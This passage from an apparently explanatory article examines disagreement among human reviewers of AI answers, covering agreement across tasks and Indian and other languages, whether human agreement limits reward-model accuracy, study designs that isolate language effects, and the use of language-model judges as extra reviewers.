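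The fourth prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. A generator is a number whose powers include every remainder that shares no factor with n except 1. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 3 is a generator, but the powers of 2 are only 2, 4 and 1, so 2 is not. One answer gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and does not solve this problem. A reviewer who knows number theory will reject that answer, but one who doesn't may be impressed by a famous algorithm and a confident explanation. The labels alone don't distinguish this disagreement from the one about necklaces.

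### Taste or mistakes?

*Diverging Preferences* reports that factors such as complexity, length and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors appear in only 14% and 24% of the coded pairs, so most disagreement seems to come from differences in taste.

But a pair can have more than one cause, so the percentages add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, or about 1.6 causes per pair. If one answer is longer and contains a false claim, the pair counts towards both rows, and the coding does not show which difference changed a reviewer's vote.

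The researchers also inferred the causes from the prompts and answers, without asking the reviewers. Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length or format, so a coder looking for a cause of disagreement will usually find one. A useful control would be to mix in pairs on which reviewers agreed and code them all without telling the coders which are which. If length differed just as noticeably in 40% of the agreed pairs, the high frequency of length differences among diverging pairs would not help explain the disagreement.

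A more serious problem is that the list has no row for a reviewer who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong side. The "errors" row counts only mistakes in the answers. A coder must therefore attribute the resulting disagreement to some feature of the material, and length is usually available as an explanation.

Some errors are also hard to notice, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Coders can miss them just as reviewers can. Three researchers who read answers on every subject from recipes to number theory will probably miss some false claims and may then code the pair as differing in style.

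Repeated judgements would give better evidence than coding. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues for measuring self-consistency alongside agreement between annotators. Hashimoto and Bernstein helped to develop "disagreement deconvolution", which uses estimates of each annotator's consistency to separate stable opinions from noise. A project would still need to check the facts on pairs like the generator one, because a reviewer could repeat the same mistake every time.

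The coding shows that most diverging pairs contain a difference that careful people could disagree about. This is enough to reject the assumption that disagreement is simply noise, but it doesn't establish what share of disagreement is due to taste.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues' finding that reward models stay decisive when reviewers split comes from tests on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, the average gap between its scores for the two answers was:

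| Reviewers' votes | Average gap in reward |
|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Diverging | 1.22 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most reviewers called a tie | 0.86 |

A small gap was also no better than chance at flagging sharply divided pairs. Reward models that give a single score scored 0.40 to 0.49 on the detection measure, where chance is 0.5. Models that predict a spread of scores reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, still far from reliable.

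On MultiPref, a language model judge named a winner about as often when reviewers disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When reviewers split between an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model designed to refuse in such cases would therefore lose points, even though reviewers disagreed about which answer was better.

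However, some decisiveness is justified, because many diverging pairs could be 3–1 votes, and the reward gap that best fits a 75% preference is ln 3, or about 1.1. A fairer test would compare each pair's reward gap with its share of votes, since the gap should be near zero only for even splits.

### Agreement by type of task

The best figures by topic come from Lv and colleagues, who had experts compare long research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs and had to pick a winner. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 (95% interval 0.412 to 0.444).

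Kappa ranged from 0.503 for law to 0.348 for arts. The experts saw the reports in random order, so chance agreement should be close to 50%. These kappas therefore correspond to raw agreement of about 75% for law and 67% for arts, a difference of about 8 percentage points.

For OpenAI's *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to compare AI models' work with a human professional's. The average comparison took more than an hour. Specialists agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting it as half a match when one called a tie and the other chose a winner. Patwardhan and colleagues report agreement overall and by model, but not by occupation, so readers cannot tell whether lawyers agree more than editors. They consider kappa and alpha less suitable for their ordered labels, but weighted kappa and ordinal alpha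 exist for such labels.

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, contains a different kind of data, physicians' judgements of whether an AI answer met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these labels and reports disagreement on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the labels were "met", two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, which puts chance-corrected agreement at roughly 0.37.

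| Task | What people judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, law | Which of two is better | about 75% | 0.503 |
| Research reports, science and technology | The same | about 74% | 0.476 |
| Research reports, daily life | The same | about 69% | 0.371 |
| Research reports, arts | The same | about 67% | 0.348 |
| Professional work | Which of two is better, or a tie | 70.8% | Not reported |
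| Medical answers | Whether one answer meets a criterion | about 78% | about 0.37 |

The medical row has the highest raw agreement but one of the lowest corrected figures, because most answers passed. It also covers judgements of single answers, so it does not show how often physicians would prefer the same answer from a pair.

Within medicine, disagreement ranged from 19.2% on how an answer expressed uncertainty (hedging) to 30.0% on whether it sought missing context. Among specialties, vascular surgery had the highest rate, at 31.8%, but on only 44 cases, compared with 20.8% for family medicine on about 6,000. No two specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

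For code, the HelpSteer3-Preference figures are no help, because its filter can make very different tasks look alike.

### Difficulty, closeness, expertise and length

Lv and colleagues describe arts and daily life as inherently subjective. Their data are compatible with that, but also with the compared reports being closer in quality in those topics. They kept only the two best reports for each question, and those two may have been more alike in some topics than in others. By the expected-agreement formula for close pairs, equally careful experts would produce the kappas for both law and arts if the paired law reports were about 30% further apart in quality than the paired arts reports.

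In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, and Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work was easier to tell from a professional's. Agreement can therefore depend on how close the candidates are, even when the occupations and tasks stay the same. Part of the effect may come from specialists recognising a model's work. They did not see the models' names, but some models had telltale habits, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Specialists who marked work down because they recognised it as a machine's would agree with each other without having judged its quality.

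The effect of missing expertise is harder to test with these studies. Lv and colleagues let experts flag pairs outside their expertise and reassigned those pairs to someone else, which removed some cases of missing expertise before they measured agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect when physicians judged cases in their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had received. They call this test underpowered, and its result is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference.

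They also found no detectable relationship between an answer's length and disagreement about whether it met a criterion. This is compatible with length appearing often in Zhang and colleagues' coding, because a long answer can meet a medical criterion as clearly as a short one, and reviewers may still disagree about which they would rather read.

Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 28.0% on prompts with reducible uncertainty, such as those where the user had left out relevant facts, 13.4% on prompts where the only uncertainty was medical and more detail would not settle it, and 13.2% on prompts with no uncertainty. Physicians could apparently agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question. However, the tags explained only about 3% of the variation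 in disagreement.

To separate these explanations, a project can change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Change | Result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates too close | Replace one candidate with a clearly weaker one | Agreement rises |
| Task hard to judge | Allow more time, or provide tools such as a way to run code | Agreement and self-consistency rise |
| Missing expertise | Give the same pairs to specialists | Specialists agree with each other more than the first reviewers did |
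| Length | Shorten the longer answer and keep its content | Some reviewers switch, and agreement rises |
| Missing context | State what the user wanted | Agreement rises |

If none of these changes helps and reviewers repeat their own choices, real differences in taste become a much better explanation.

### Stratifying by quality gap

A project that cannot run all these experiments should at least compare tasks at the same quality gap before it calls one of them subjective:

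1. Build pairs with a known gap. For example, take a good answer and make a copy with one small omission, another with a serious omission, and another with several errors.
2. Sort the pairs into narrow, medium and wide gaps.
3. Calculate agreement for each task within each band.
4. Average the bands with the same weights for every task.

Suppose a project has 300 pairs for each of three tasks. The table gives agreement in each band, with the number of pairs in brackets.

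| Quality gap | Legal questions | Short stories | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 82% (180) | 82% (30) | 66% (100) |
| Medium | 68% (90) | 68% (90) | 60% (100) |
| Narrow | 52% (30) | 52% (180) | 52% (100) |
| All pairs as collected | 75% | 60% | 59% |
| Bands weighted equally | 67% | 67% | 59% |

Raw agreement is similarly low for stories and advice. Agreement on stories is low because many of the pairs are close in quality. When the quality gap between the answers is the same, reviewers agree about stories as often as they do about legal questions. On advice, however, reviewers often disagree even when one answer has serious faults. The project should focus its investigation on advice, where the rubric may be vague, the prompts may leave out too much, or people may want different things.

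With 30 pairs, each judged by two reviewers, an agreement rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a real project would need a few hundred pairs in each band.

Researchers cannot estimate the quality gap between two answers from the same votes whose disagreement they are studying. If half the reviewers strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the even split makes the answers look close in quality. Sorting pairs by votes would therefore put the strongest differences in taste among the pairs with a narrow quality gap, and wrongly attribute the disagreement to similar quality. Similarly, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split most often on answers of middling quality, but they measured quality by the share of "met" labels, which is low or high only when physicians mostly agree. When they estimated quality without the case in question, it explained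 only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Planted faults avoid this circularity, but they test only whether reviewers agree about faults. They cannot measure how far apart two sound answers are, so a project should also include ordinary pairs from the models it wants to compare.

### Does human agreement cap a model's accuracy?

Developers often treat human agreement as the best score a model can reach. Lv and colleagues, for example, call their experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Their best system picked the experts' preferred report 65.68% of the time. They conclude that it closed most of the gap to that bound and that truly ambiguous pairs cause most of the remaining errors.

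A model can agree with individual reviewers more often than they agree with each other, because when two reviewers disagree on a binary label, the model must match one of them. In HealthBench, nearly every case has two physicians, and they disagree on 22.5% of cases. A model that matched both physicians whenever they agreed would match one of the two on the rest. It would therefore agree with individual physicians 89% of the time on average, compared with about 78% agreement between the physicians.

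That model would need to know the labels in advance, but the argument also works for new labels. If a share p of reviewers prefers candidate A and m = 2p − 1, the expected agreement between two reviewers is (1 + m²)/2, as for close pairs. A model that always picks the more popular candidate agrees with a random reviewer with probability

$$\frac{1 + |m|}{2}$$

Because |m| is at most 1, it is at least as large as m², so this model matches a reviewer at least as often as another reviewer would. If 80% of reviewers prefer A, two of them agree 68% of the time, but the model matches one of them 80% of the time because it always gives the popular answer. The best achievable accuracy is therefore at least as high as human agreement.

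In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who labelled items as positive or negative, with a probability that depended on a single number attached to each item. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on those noisy labels agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other. Average kappa was 0.35 between the model and the annotators, and 0.16 between the two annotators. The corresponding F1 scores, which reflect both missed positives and false alarms, were 0.67 and 0.58.

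The researchers then made the task less favourable to the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how noisy they were, withheld a relevant variable from the model, and made the model's own answers noisy. The model still led in 46 of 54 combinations. Different thresholds increased its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. All eight losses occurred when the model lacked the relevant variable.

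Those losses are the main limit on the argument. A real reward model has to predict what people will like from two long texts, and it may miss much of what influences them. When it does, it will score below human agreement, as many models do. Richie and colleagues also found that human agreement and model accuracy tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.48), which may be why people mistake human agreement for a limit on model accuracy. Low agreement is still a reasonable warning that a model will be less accurate, even though it doesn't limit how accurate the model can be.

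For the research reports, the test compares the model with the majority vote of three experts, and the best possible score depends on how the experts' disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair were equally difficult, 71.4% agreement would mean that each expert picks the more popular report about 83% of the time, and a model that always picked it would match the majority on 92% of pairs. If the experts instead always agreed on 43% of pairs and were equally likely to pick either report on the rest, no model could be expected to exceed 71.4%. With three forced choices per pair, both cases produce the same raw agreement and the same share of unanimous votes, so these figures cannot show which is closer to the truth. The best possible score lies between 71% and 92%, and the system's 65.68% could be close to it or far below.

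More labels on a sample of pairs would narrow that range. If ten experts judged each of 200 pairs, their votes would show how many pairs really divide experts evenly. A simpler option is to have a fourth expert judge the test pairs and count how often that person matches the majority of the first three. This gives a human score on the same test as the model's, though a good model could still exceed it.

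Where a correct answer exists, a model's accuracy measured against human labels can also understate its true accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. For example, if a model is right on 90% of two-way choices, the human labels are right on 80%, and their errors are independent, the model will match the labels only 74% of the time. But a reward model learns from human labels and may also learn their mistakes. If it copied all of them, it would match the labels perfectly and still be right only 80% of the time.

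## Comparing agreement across languages

Comparing languages has the same weakness as comparing tasks, because agreement can differ when the candidates or the reviewers differ. Languages are harder to compare because both usually change at once. A project can ask the same people to judge code and short stories, but few of its English reviewers will be able to read Odia.

### Ten Indian languages

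The most direct evidence comes from *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which compared 30 language models across ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts for each language: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. They followed the same guidelines in every language but did not translate each other's prompts. One Kannada prompt is about why film actors do not become prominent in politics in Karnataka, as they do in neighbouring states.

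For each prompt, the researchers paired every model's answer with every other model's, which gave 21,690 comparisons, including some repeats. Three native speakers judged each comparison on a smartphone without seeing the models' names. They chose one of the answers or a tie and recorded a spoken reason. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge every comparison and measured how well its judgments matched the three people's combined verdict.

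| Prompts | Agreement between people | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement of people with GPT-4 | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 0.54 | 69% | 0.49 |
| Cultural | 67% | 0.50 | 65% | 0.44 |
| Health and finance | 73% | 0.57 | 73% | 0.55 |

Raw agreement of 70% and a kappa of 0.54 imply chance agreement of about 35%, close to the minimum for three labels. Ties must therefore have been common, probably between a fifth and a half of all labels, which affects comparisons with forced-choice results. The experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues agreed slightly more often (71.4%), but their kappa was only 0.428 because they had to pick a winner.

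Agreement may be lower on cultural prompts because people's preferences differ more on cultural topics, or because the models' answers to these prompts were closer in quality. The six-point gap is also less certain because all 21,690 comparisons come from only 200 prompts, half of them cultural. If agreement varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap would have a margin of error of about four points. Within a single language, which has only ten prompts of each kind, the margin would be about 13 points.

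Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of the pairings with the answers in the opposite order. On average, more than 90% of verdicts stayed the same, so position bias was small. The paper does not specify whether a verdict is one person's label or the majority of three, which would be more stable. If the verdicts are individual labels, they also suggest that reviewers disagreed mainly because of stable differences between them, since reviewers this consistent could agree on far more than 70% of pairs.

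### What the Indian figures show by language

Watts and colleagues plot kappa for each language but give numerical values only as averages. They report that people agreed with each other more than with GPT-4 in every language except Hindi and Kannada. They do give numerical values by language for Kendall's tau, which measures how closely people's ranking of the models matched GPT-4's. Some rankings come from the comparisons and others from separate ratings of each answer.

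| Language | Models | Comparisons | Tau, rankings from comparisons | Tau, rankings from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 20 | 4,180 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Bengali | 15 | 2,310 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Telugu | 15 | 2,310 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Kannada | 14 | 2,002 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Malayalam | 14 | 2,002 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Odia | 14 | 2,002 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Tamil | 14 | 2,002 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Gujarati | 13 | 1,715 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
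| Punjabi | 13 | 1,715 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Marathi | 12 | 1,452 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

On individual comparisons, GPT-4 agreed least with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, yet the human and GPT-4 rankings of the Marathi models match closely. Ties are a likely reason, since GPT-4 called fewer of them than people did, and seven of the 12 Marathi models lie within about 130 Elo points of each other at the bottom of the human ranking. When people judged that both answers contained invented content, they picked a winner 53% of the time, while GPT-4 picked one 87% of the time. Such mismatches lower agreement on single pairs but may barely change the order of the models.

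The models also differed in quality between languages. People gave GPT-3.5-Turbo an average of 4.50 in Hindi and 0 in Odia, out of a total of five points for language, task quality and accuracy. Four of the 14 Odia models averaged 0, and at least one of them appears in 46 of the 91 possible pairings. Many of those comparisons were probably easy, because reviewers can quickly reject a gibberish answer or call a tie if both are gibberish. No Hindi model scored that badly. But reviewers complained that grammatical errors made the Odia and Tamil answers hard to read. A difference in agreement between Hindi and Odia could therefore come entirely from the models.

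An analyst with the individual labels could compare the languages more fairly by keeping only the ten models that appear in all ten languages, but GPT-3.5-Turbo is one of them. One advantage of the study is that a single company, Karya, recruited and trained all the reviewers. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so a repeat with current ones would probably contain fewer easy pairs.

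### Russian, Serbian and the choice of opponent

Also in 2024, the developers of Aya, an open model for 101 languages, had people compare its answers with those of other models. To check reliability, they collected a second judgement on 100 prompts in each of five languages. The 95% intervals below were calculated from the published agreement rates.

| Language | Aya's opponent | Raw agreement | Interval | Cohen's kappa |
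|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | mT0x | 77% | 68–84% | 0.5 |
| French | mT0x | 65% | 55–74% | 0.3 |
| Spanish | mT0 | 67% | 57–75% | 0.3 |
| English | Aya Safe | 71% | 61–79% | 0.5 |
| Serbian | Aya Safe | 57% | 47–66% | 0.3 |

Agreement is 20 points higher in Russian than in Serbian, with an interval of about 7 to 33 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the Russian reviewers compared Aya with mT0x, a weaker model, while the Serbian reviewers compared it with Aya Safe, a safety-trained version of Aya. Two versions of one model often give similar answers, and even careful reviewers agree less when the answers are close.

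In a larger set of labels, both the level of agreement and the order of languages changed with the opponent. Aya's developers also compared people's choices with GPT-4's on 200 prompts for each language and opponent. When the opponent was mT0x, agreement was higher in Serbian (78%) than in Russian (69%), but when it was Aya Safe, agreement was lower in Serbian (48%) than in Russian (63%). In Hindi, agreement fell from 79% to 39% when Aya Safe replaced mT0x.

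Agreement between reviewers may depend less on which models they compare than agreement between reviewers and GPT-4 does. English reviewers comparing Aya with Aya Safe agreed with each other more often than French reviewers comparing Aya with mT0x. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gap between Russian and Serbian is due to the models being compared.

Comparisons between languages with the same opponent are better. Russian leads French by 12 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 24.5, and English leads Serbian by 14 points, with an interval from about 1 to 27. Even these comparisons do not isolate language, because each language had different reviewers. The English reviewers also read the original prompts, while the others read professionally corrected translations.

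Raw agreement can also rise because one candidate wins more often. In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026), native speakers of eight languages compared two speech models with a baseline. A model judge matched their consensus on 75.6% of pairs for Qwen2.5-Omni and 52.4% for GPT-Audio, whose answers were similar in quality to the baseline's. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 70% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 42% for GPT-Audio, which is why kappa was almost the same for both, at 0.186 and 0.185. A language in which one model usually wins can therefore have much higher raw agreement than a language with evenly matched models, even if kappa is the same.

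### Small reviewer pools

Many newer studies publish agreement by language, but often with so few reviewers that one person can determine a language's result. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a model judge's choices with those of one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, who judged about 100 pairs. Kappa was 0.657 for English, 0.627 for Korean and 0.646 for Chinese. The similarity is encouraging, but with one reviewer per language, the effect of a strict Korean reviewer can't be separated from that of a difficult Korean dataset.

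In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rate answers about Arab, Chinese and Japanese culture from 1 to 10. To measure agreement, they recruited four more Chinese and four more Japanese reviewers, but only one more Arab reviewer. Alpha was 0.86 for Arab culture, 0.84 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the answers and so is closer to a preference, was 0.71 for Arab culture, 0.75 for Chinese and 0.77 for Japanese. Agreement was therefore higher for Arab culture than for Chinese by alpha, but lower by tau.

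The dialect study by Painter and colleagues is a useful test because reviewers of all three varieties of English answered the same questions about the same 25 prompts.

| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model and dialect-trained model | 32% | 28% | 60% |
| Broad training and training for one variety | 28% | 40% | 72% |
| Dialect-trained model before and after further training | 48% | 64% | 64% |
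| Most dialectal of three answers, no ties | 24% | 12% | 40% |
| Average | 33% | 36% | 59% |

Painter and colleagues suggest that Australian features are subtler and therefore harder to notice. Their software found dialect markers in only 3.3% of the answers from models trained for Australian English, compared with 10.0% for Northern British. But it found markers in 37.7% of the Indian answers, and the Indian reviewers agreed only slightly more often than the Australians, so subtlety cannot explain both low averages. With two reviewers per variety, one with an unusual idea of what sounds dialectal could lower every agreement figure for that variety.

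More reviewers will not help in comparing agreement across languages if each language has too few pairs. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) has 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties, an average of 137 each. With 137 pairs, an agreement rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Agreement is not always lower in low-resource languages, which have little text for training models. In *M-GATE* (2026), which uses five-point ratings, model judges agreed with people as well in these languages as in high-resource ones.

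### Translation, script and vendor

Translated prompts can lower agreement for reasons unrelated to the reviewers. A prompt may be ambiguous because it was translated badly, or it may mention an institution that the reviewers' country does not have. Writing prompts separately in each language, as the Indian speakers did, avoids these problems, but then the prompts differ between languages. An analyst can still compare original and translated prompts within each language if the project recorded which prompts were translated.

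A language name can also cover several varieties or scripts. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, and Wang and colleagues did not distinguish Simplified from Traditional characters when they selected prompts. Readers in Beijing and Taipei may disagree about script or vocabulary, and recording the language only as "Chinese" would hide the pattern. The project should record the variety and script of each answer, and which ones each reviewer normally reads.

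The same dataset shows that the effects of language and vendor can be hard to separate. Its multilingual labels came from a different vendor and are more hedged than the rest, peaking near 0 rather than near −2 and +2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor for the non-multilingual labels may have trained its reviewers to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

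The multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT before April 2023. Models were weaker then, especially outside English, and users may have kept their requests simple. If they did, different models might give answers of similar quality.

Each explanation has some evidence. The code prompts also come from ShareGPT, yet their labels are about as firm as those in the general and science parts, so the prompt source cannot be the whole explanation. But labels in the older HelpSteer2-Preference, which used English prompts from ShareGPT, also peak near 0. Neither explanation has much to do with how speakers of Korean or French judge answers.

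Hedged labels also lower weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between reviewers with the overall spread of the labels. The standard deviation of the stored labels is 1.700 in the multilingual part and 2.042 in the general part, whose kappa is 0.896. If reviewers in both parts were equally far apart on a typical pair, the narrower spread would give the multilingual part a kappa of about

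$$1 - (1 - 0.896) \times \frac{2.042^2}{1.700^2} \approx 0.85$$

The actual figure is 0.857. The calculation is rough because it uses the spread of the combined labels instead of the individual ones, and both kappas come from filtered data. Still, the lower kappa is not evidence that the multilingual reviewers were less careful.

### Standardising the mix of tasks

Languages in the same dataset often have different mixes of tasks. Suppose reviewers agree on 80% of code pairs and 60% of creative-writing pairs in both English and Korean. Code makes up 75% of the English pairs but only 25% of the Korean ones.

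| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 80% (150 pairs) | 80% (50 pairs) |
| Creative writing | 60% (50 pairs) | 60% (150 pairs) |
| All pairs as collected | 75% | 65% |
| Standardised to half code, half writing | 70% | 70% |

The ten-point gap comes entirely from the mix. To remove it, an analyst can treat tasks like the quality bands in the earlier example and average them with the same weights for every language:

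$$A^*_\ell = \sum_t w_t A_{\ell t}$$

Here $A_{\ell t}$ is agreement in language ℓ on task t, and $w_t$ is the share of task t in the common mix.

Standardising reduces precision somewhat because it gives extra weight to tasks with few pairs. The English figure has a margin of error of about 6 points as collected and 7.5 after standardisation. If a language has no pairs for some task, the analyst has to leave that task out for every language.

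The choice of task weights matters when the gap between languages varies by task. If Korean agreement were instead 70% on both code and writing, equal weights would put both languages at 70%. English would be five points ahead if code made up 75% of the mix, and five points behind if it made up 25%. The analyst should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results, for example from the mix of tasks users bring, and also publish agreement for each task.

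For kappa, the analyst should calculate observed and chance agreement within each task, average each separately across tasks using the same weights, and then apply the usual formula. Otherwise, a label that is common in one task changes the chance correction for another.

The same method works for prompt origin or any other recorded difference, as long as both languages have pairs in every category. It cannot correct for a difference that always coincides with language. For example, if one vendor did all the Korean work and another did all the English work, weighting cannot separate the effect of the vendor from the effect of the language.

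### A design that isolates language

To separate them, the project has to control who judges what. The following design compares English and Korean:

1. Choose anchor items, the pairs that both groups of reviewers will judge. Half should have prompts originally written in English and half in Korean, and each needs a translation into the other language.
2. Match the candidates by translating the same two answers. Asking the same two models to answer again in Korean is not enough, because the quality gap between them may change.
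3. Recruit bilingual reviewers through one vendor, train them together and divide them at random into two groups. Use one rubric, with checked translations if reviewers do not all read it in the same language.
4. Cross the assignment, so that every reviewer works in both languages but sees each item in only one. At least two people in each group should judge every item.

Suppose the agreement rates within each group are:

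| | Item set 1 | Item set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | English, 78% | Korean, 66% |
| Group Y | Korean, 70% | English, 66% |

Agreement is 12 points higher in English than in Korean for group X, but 4 points lower for group Y. Averaging across the groups gives 72% for English and 68% for Korean, a difference of 4 points. Each average includes both groups and both item sets, so a more consistent group or an easier set raises both averages equally. This assumes that the effects of group, item set and language are additive. If group X were especially good at English items, for instance, part of the measured difference could be due to that skill rather than to language.

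A four-point difference in agreement between two languages is hard to detect. At about 70% agreement, a project with one pair of reviewers per item in each language would need roughly 1,000 items to bring the margin of error on the difference down to four points. It would need fewer if reviewers tended to disagree on the same items in both languages.

The design also allows comparisons between English and Korean labels on the same item, which can reveal differences that high agreement within each language would not. If reviewers agree 70% of the time within each language but only 60% across languages, something about the language version changed which answer they preferred.

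Some of that gap could come from rewording alone, since translation also changes the wording. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, which compares the reasoning that models write out in different languages. As a control, they paraphrased each question in English. The models' reasoning matched more closely between two English versions of a question than between English and another language. A preference project could have some reviewers judge an English paraphrase of each anchor item. If agreement between judgments of the original and the paraphrase also fell to 60%, the change of language would probably not be the cause.

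Bilingual reviewers may not judge as other Korean speakers do, since many of them have studied or worked abroad. A project that will rely on Korean speakers who know little English should have some of them judge the Korean versions too. It can then compare groups that differ in one respect at a time:

| Comparison | What stays the same | Likely source of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinguals in English and in Korean, with crossed assignment | Reviewer groups and underlying items | The language version, including its translation |
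| Bilinguals and other Korean speakers, on Korean anchor items | Text | The reviewers |
| Two vendors' Korean teams, on the same anchor items | Text and language | Recruitment or training |
| One Korean team, on anchor items and on its usual items | Reviewers and language | The prompts or candidates |

Suppose agreement in a project's main dataset is 75% in English and 60% in Korean, but both teams reach 70% on the anchor items. The gap in the main dataset would probably come from its prompts or candidates, and retraining the Korean reviewers would waste money.

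### What translation can change in an anchor item

Anchor items are useful only if translation preserves the difference between the two candidates. A translator can erase that difference by correcting a grammatical mistake in the worse answer. If the mistake was the main reason to reject that answer, agreement on the translated version will fall even though the reviewers are just as careful.

Translation can also add a difference between the two candidates. Korean verb endings express politeness, so a translator has to choose a level of formality that the English text may not specify. If one candidate sounds polite and the other blunt, reviewers may agree more often in Korean, but about a difference in tone that was not in the original pair. Using one translator for both candidates, with written instructions about tone, reduces this risk.

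Word-for-word phrasing can also sway reviewers. The native speakers in the study by Nakai and colleagues mostly preferred natural phrasing to phrasing copied from another language, even for everyday activities. If both candidates sound translated, reviewers may have no preference and call more ties. A project could mistake the extra ties for a feature of the language, which is one reason to take anchor items from both languages. If agreement on each set of items is lower in the language they were translated into, the translation is probably responsible.

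Answers in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference are also shorter, averaging 1,157 characters compared with 1,734 in the general part. Wang and colleagues attribute this to compact scripts such as Chinese and Korean. A rubric that penalises answers above a certain number of characters would therefore be more lenient in Chinese than in English.

Cultural prompts are the hardest to translate. An English question about how much to tip a waiter is routine for an American, but translated into Korean it becomes a question about foreign customs. A question about Korean etiquette would be more natural, but the two versions would no longer be the same item. Prompts about arithmetic or general science are safer to translate, though agreement on them is weak evidence of agreement on cultural prompts.

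Bilingual checkers can find many of these problems before the main study. For *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), two people for each of 38 languages rated whether translated items kept their intended sensitivity and logical structure. The checkers gave the same rating 90.2% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.725. These averages could hide poor agreement in one language, so a project should publish the results for each language. It should also count the items that the checkers rejected, because two checkers who both reject a translation still count as agreeing.

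For preference data, the checkers should see both candidate answers in both languages. Besides checking each text separately, they should check whether each answer has the same strengths and faults, relative to the other, as in the original. If not, the project team should correct the translation or drop the item from every language before anyone judges it.

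## Language models as additional reviewers

Many languages in a multilingual project have only two or three reviewers, and a model judge can label thousands of pairs for less than one more person would cost. A project could use the model to replace a reviewer, to add another vote, or to flag pairs for a person to check. Each use needs its own evidence, and overall agreement with people is not enough to justify any of them.

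| Use | Figure to measure |
|---|---|
| Replacing a reviewer | The model's agreement with the remaining reviewers, compared with that of the person it would replace |
| Adding a vote | How often the model is right on pairs where the reviewers split |
| Flagging pairs | The share of wrong labels it flags, and the share of its flags that are wrong labels |

Suppose two reviewers each find the better answer 70% of the time, independently. They are both right on 49% of pairs and disagree on 42%. If a coin toss settles the disagreements, accuracy is 70%. If a model settles them and is right on 80% of these split pairs, accuracy rises to 83%. But split pairs are often hard for models too, and if the model is right on only 40% of them, accuracy falls to 66%. The model's accuracy on the other pairs doesn't matter, because it can't outvote two reviewers who agree. Experts therefore need to label a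 sample of split pairs to measure the gain. If the reviewers are there to represent the public, a model should not have a vote.

A judge that agrees more with the labels can be a worse choice for flagging wrong ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a project rechecks every pair on which the judge disagrees with the label. Two judges are both right on 80% of the correctly labelled pairs. On the wrongly labelled pairs, Judge 1 is also right 80% of the time, but Judge 2 is right only 30% of the time because it tends to make the same mistakes as the reviewers. Judge 2 therefore agrees with more of the labels overall (79%, compared with 74% for Judge 1) but flags only 30 of the 100 wrong labels, while Judge 1 flags 80.

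| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | 74% | 79% |
| Pairs flagged | 260 | 210 |
| Wrong labels found | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The project also has to recheck a random sample of unflagged pairs, or it will never learn how many errors the judge missed.

### Why models agree with each other

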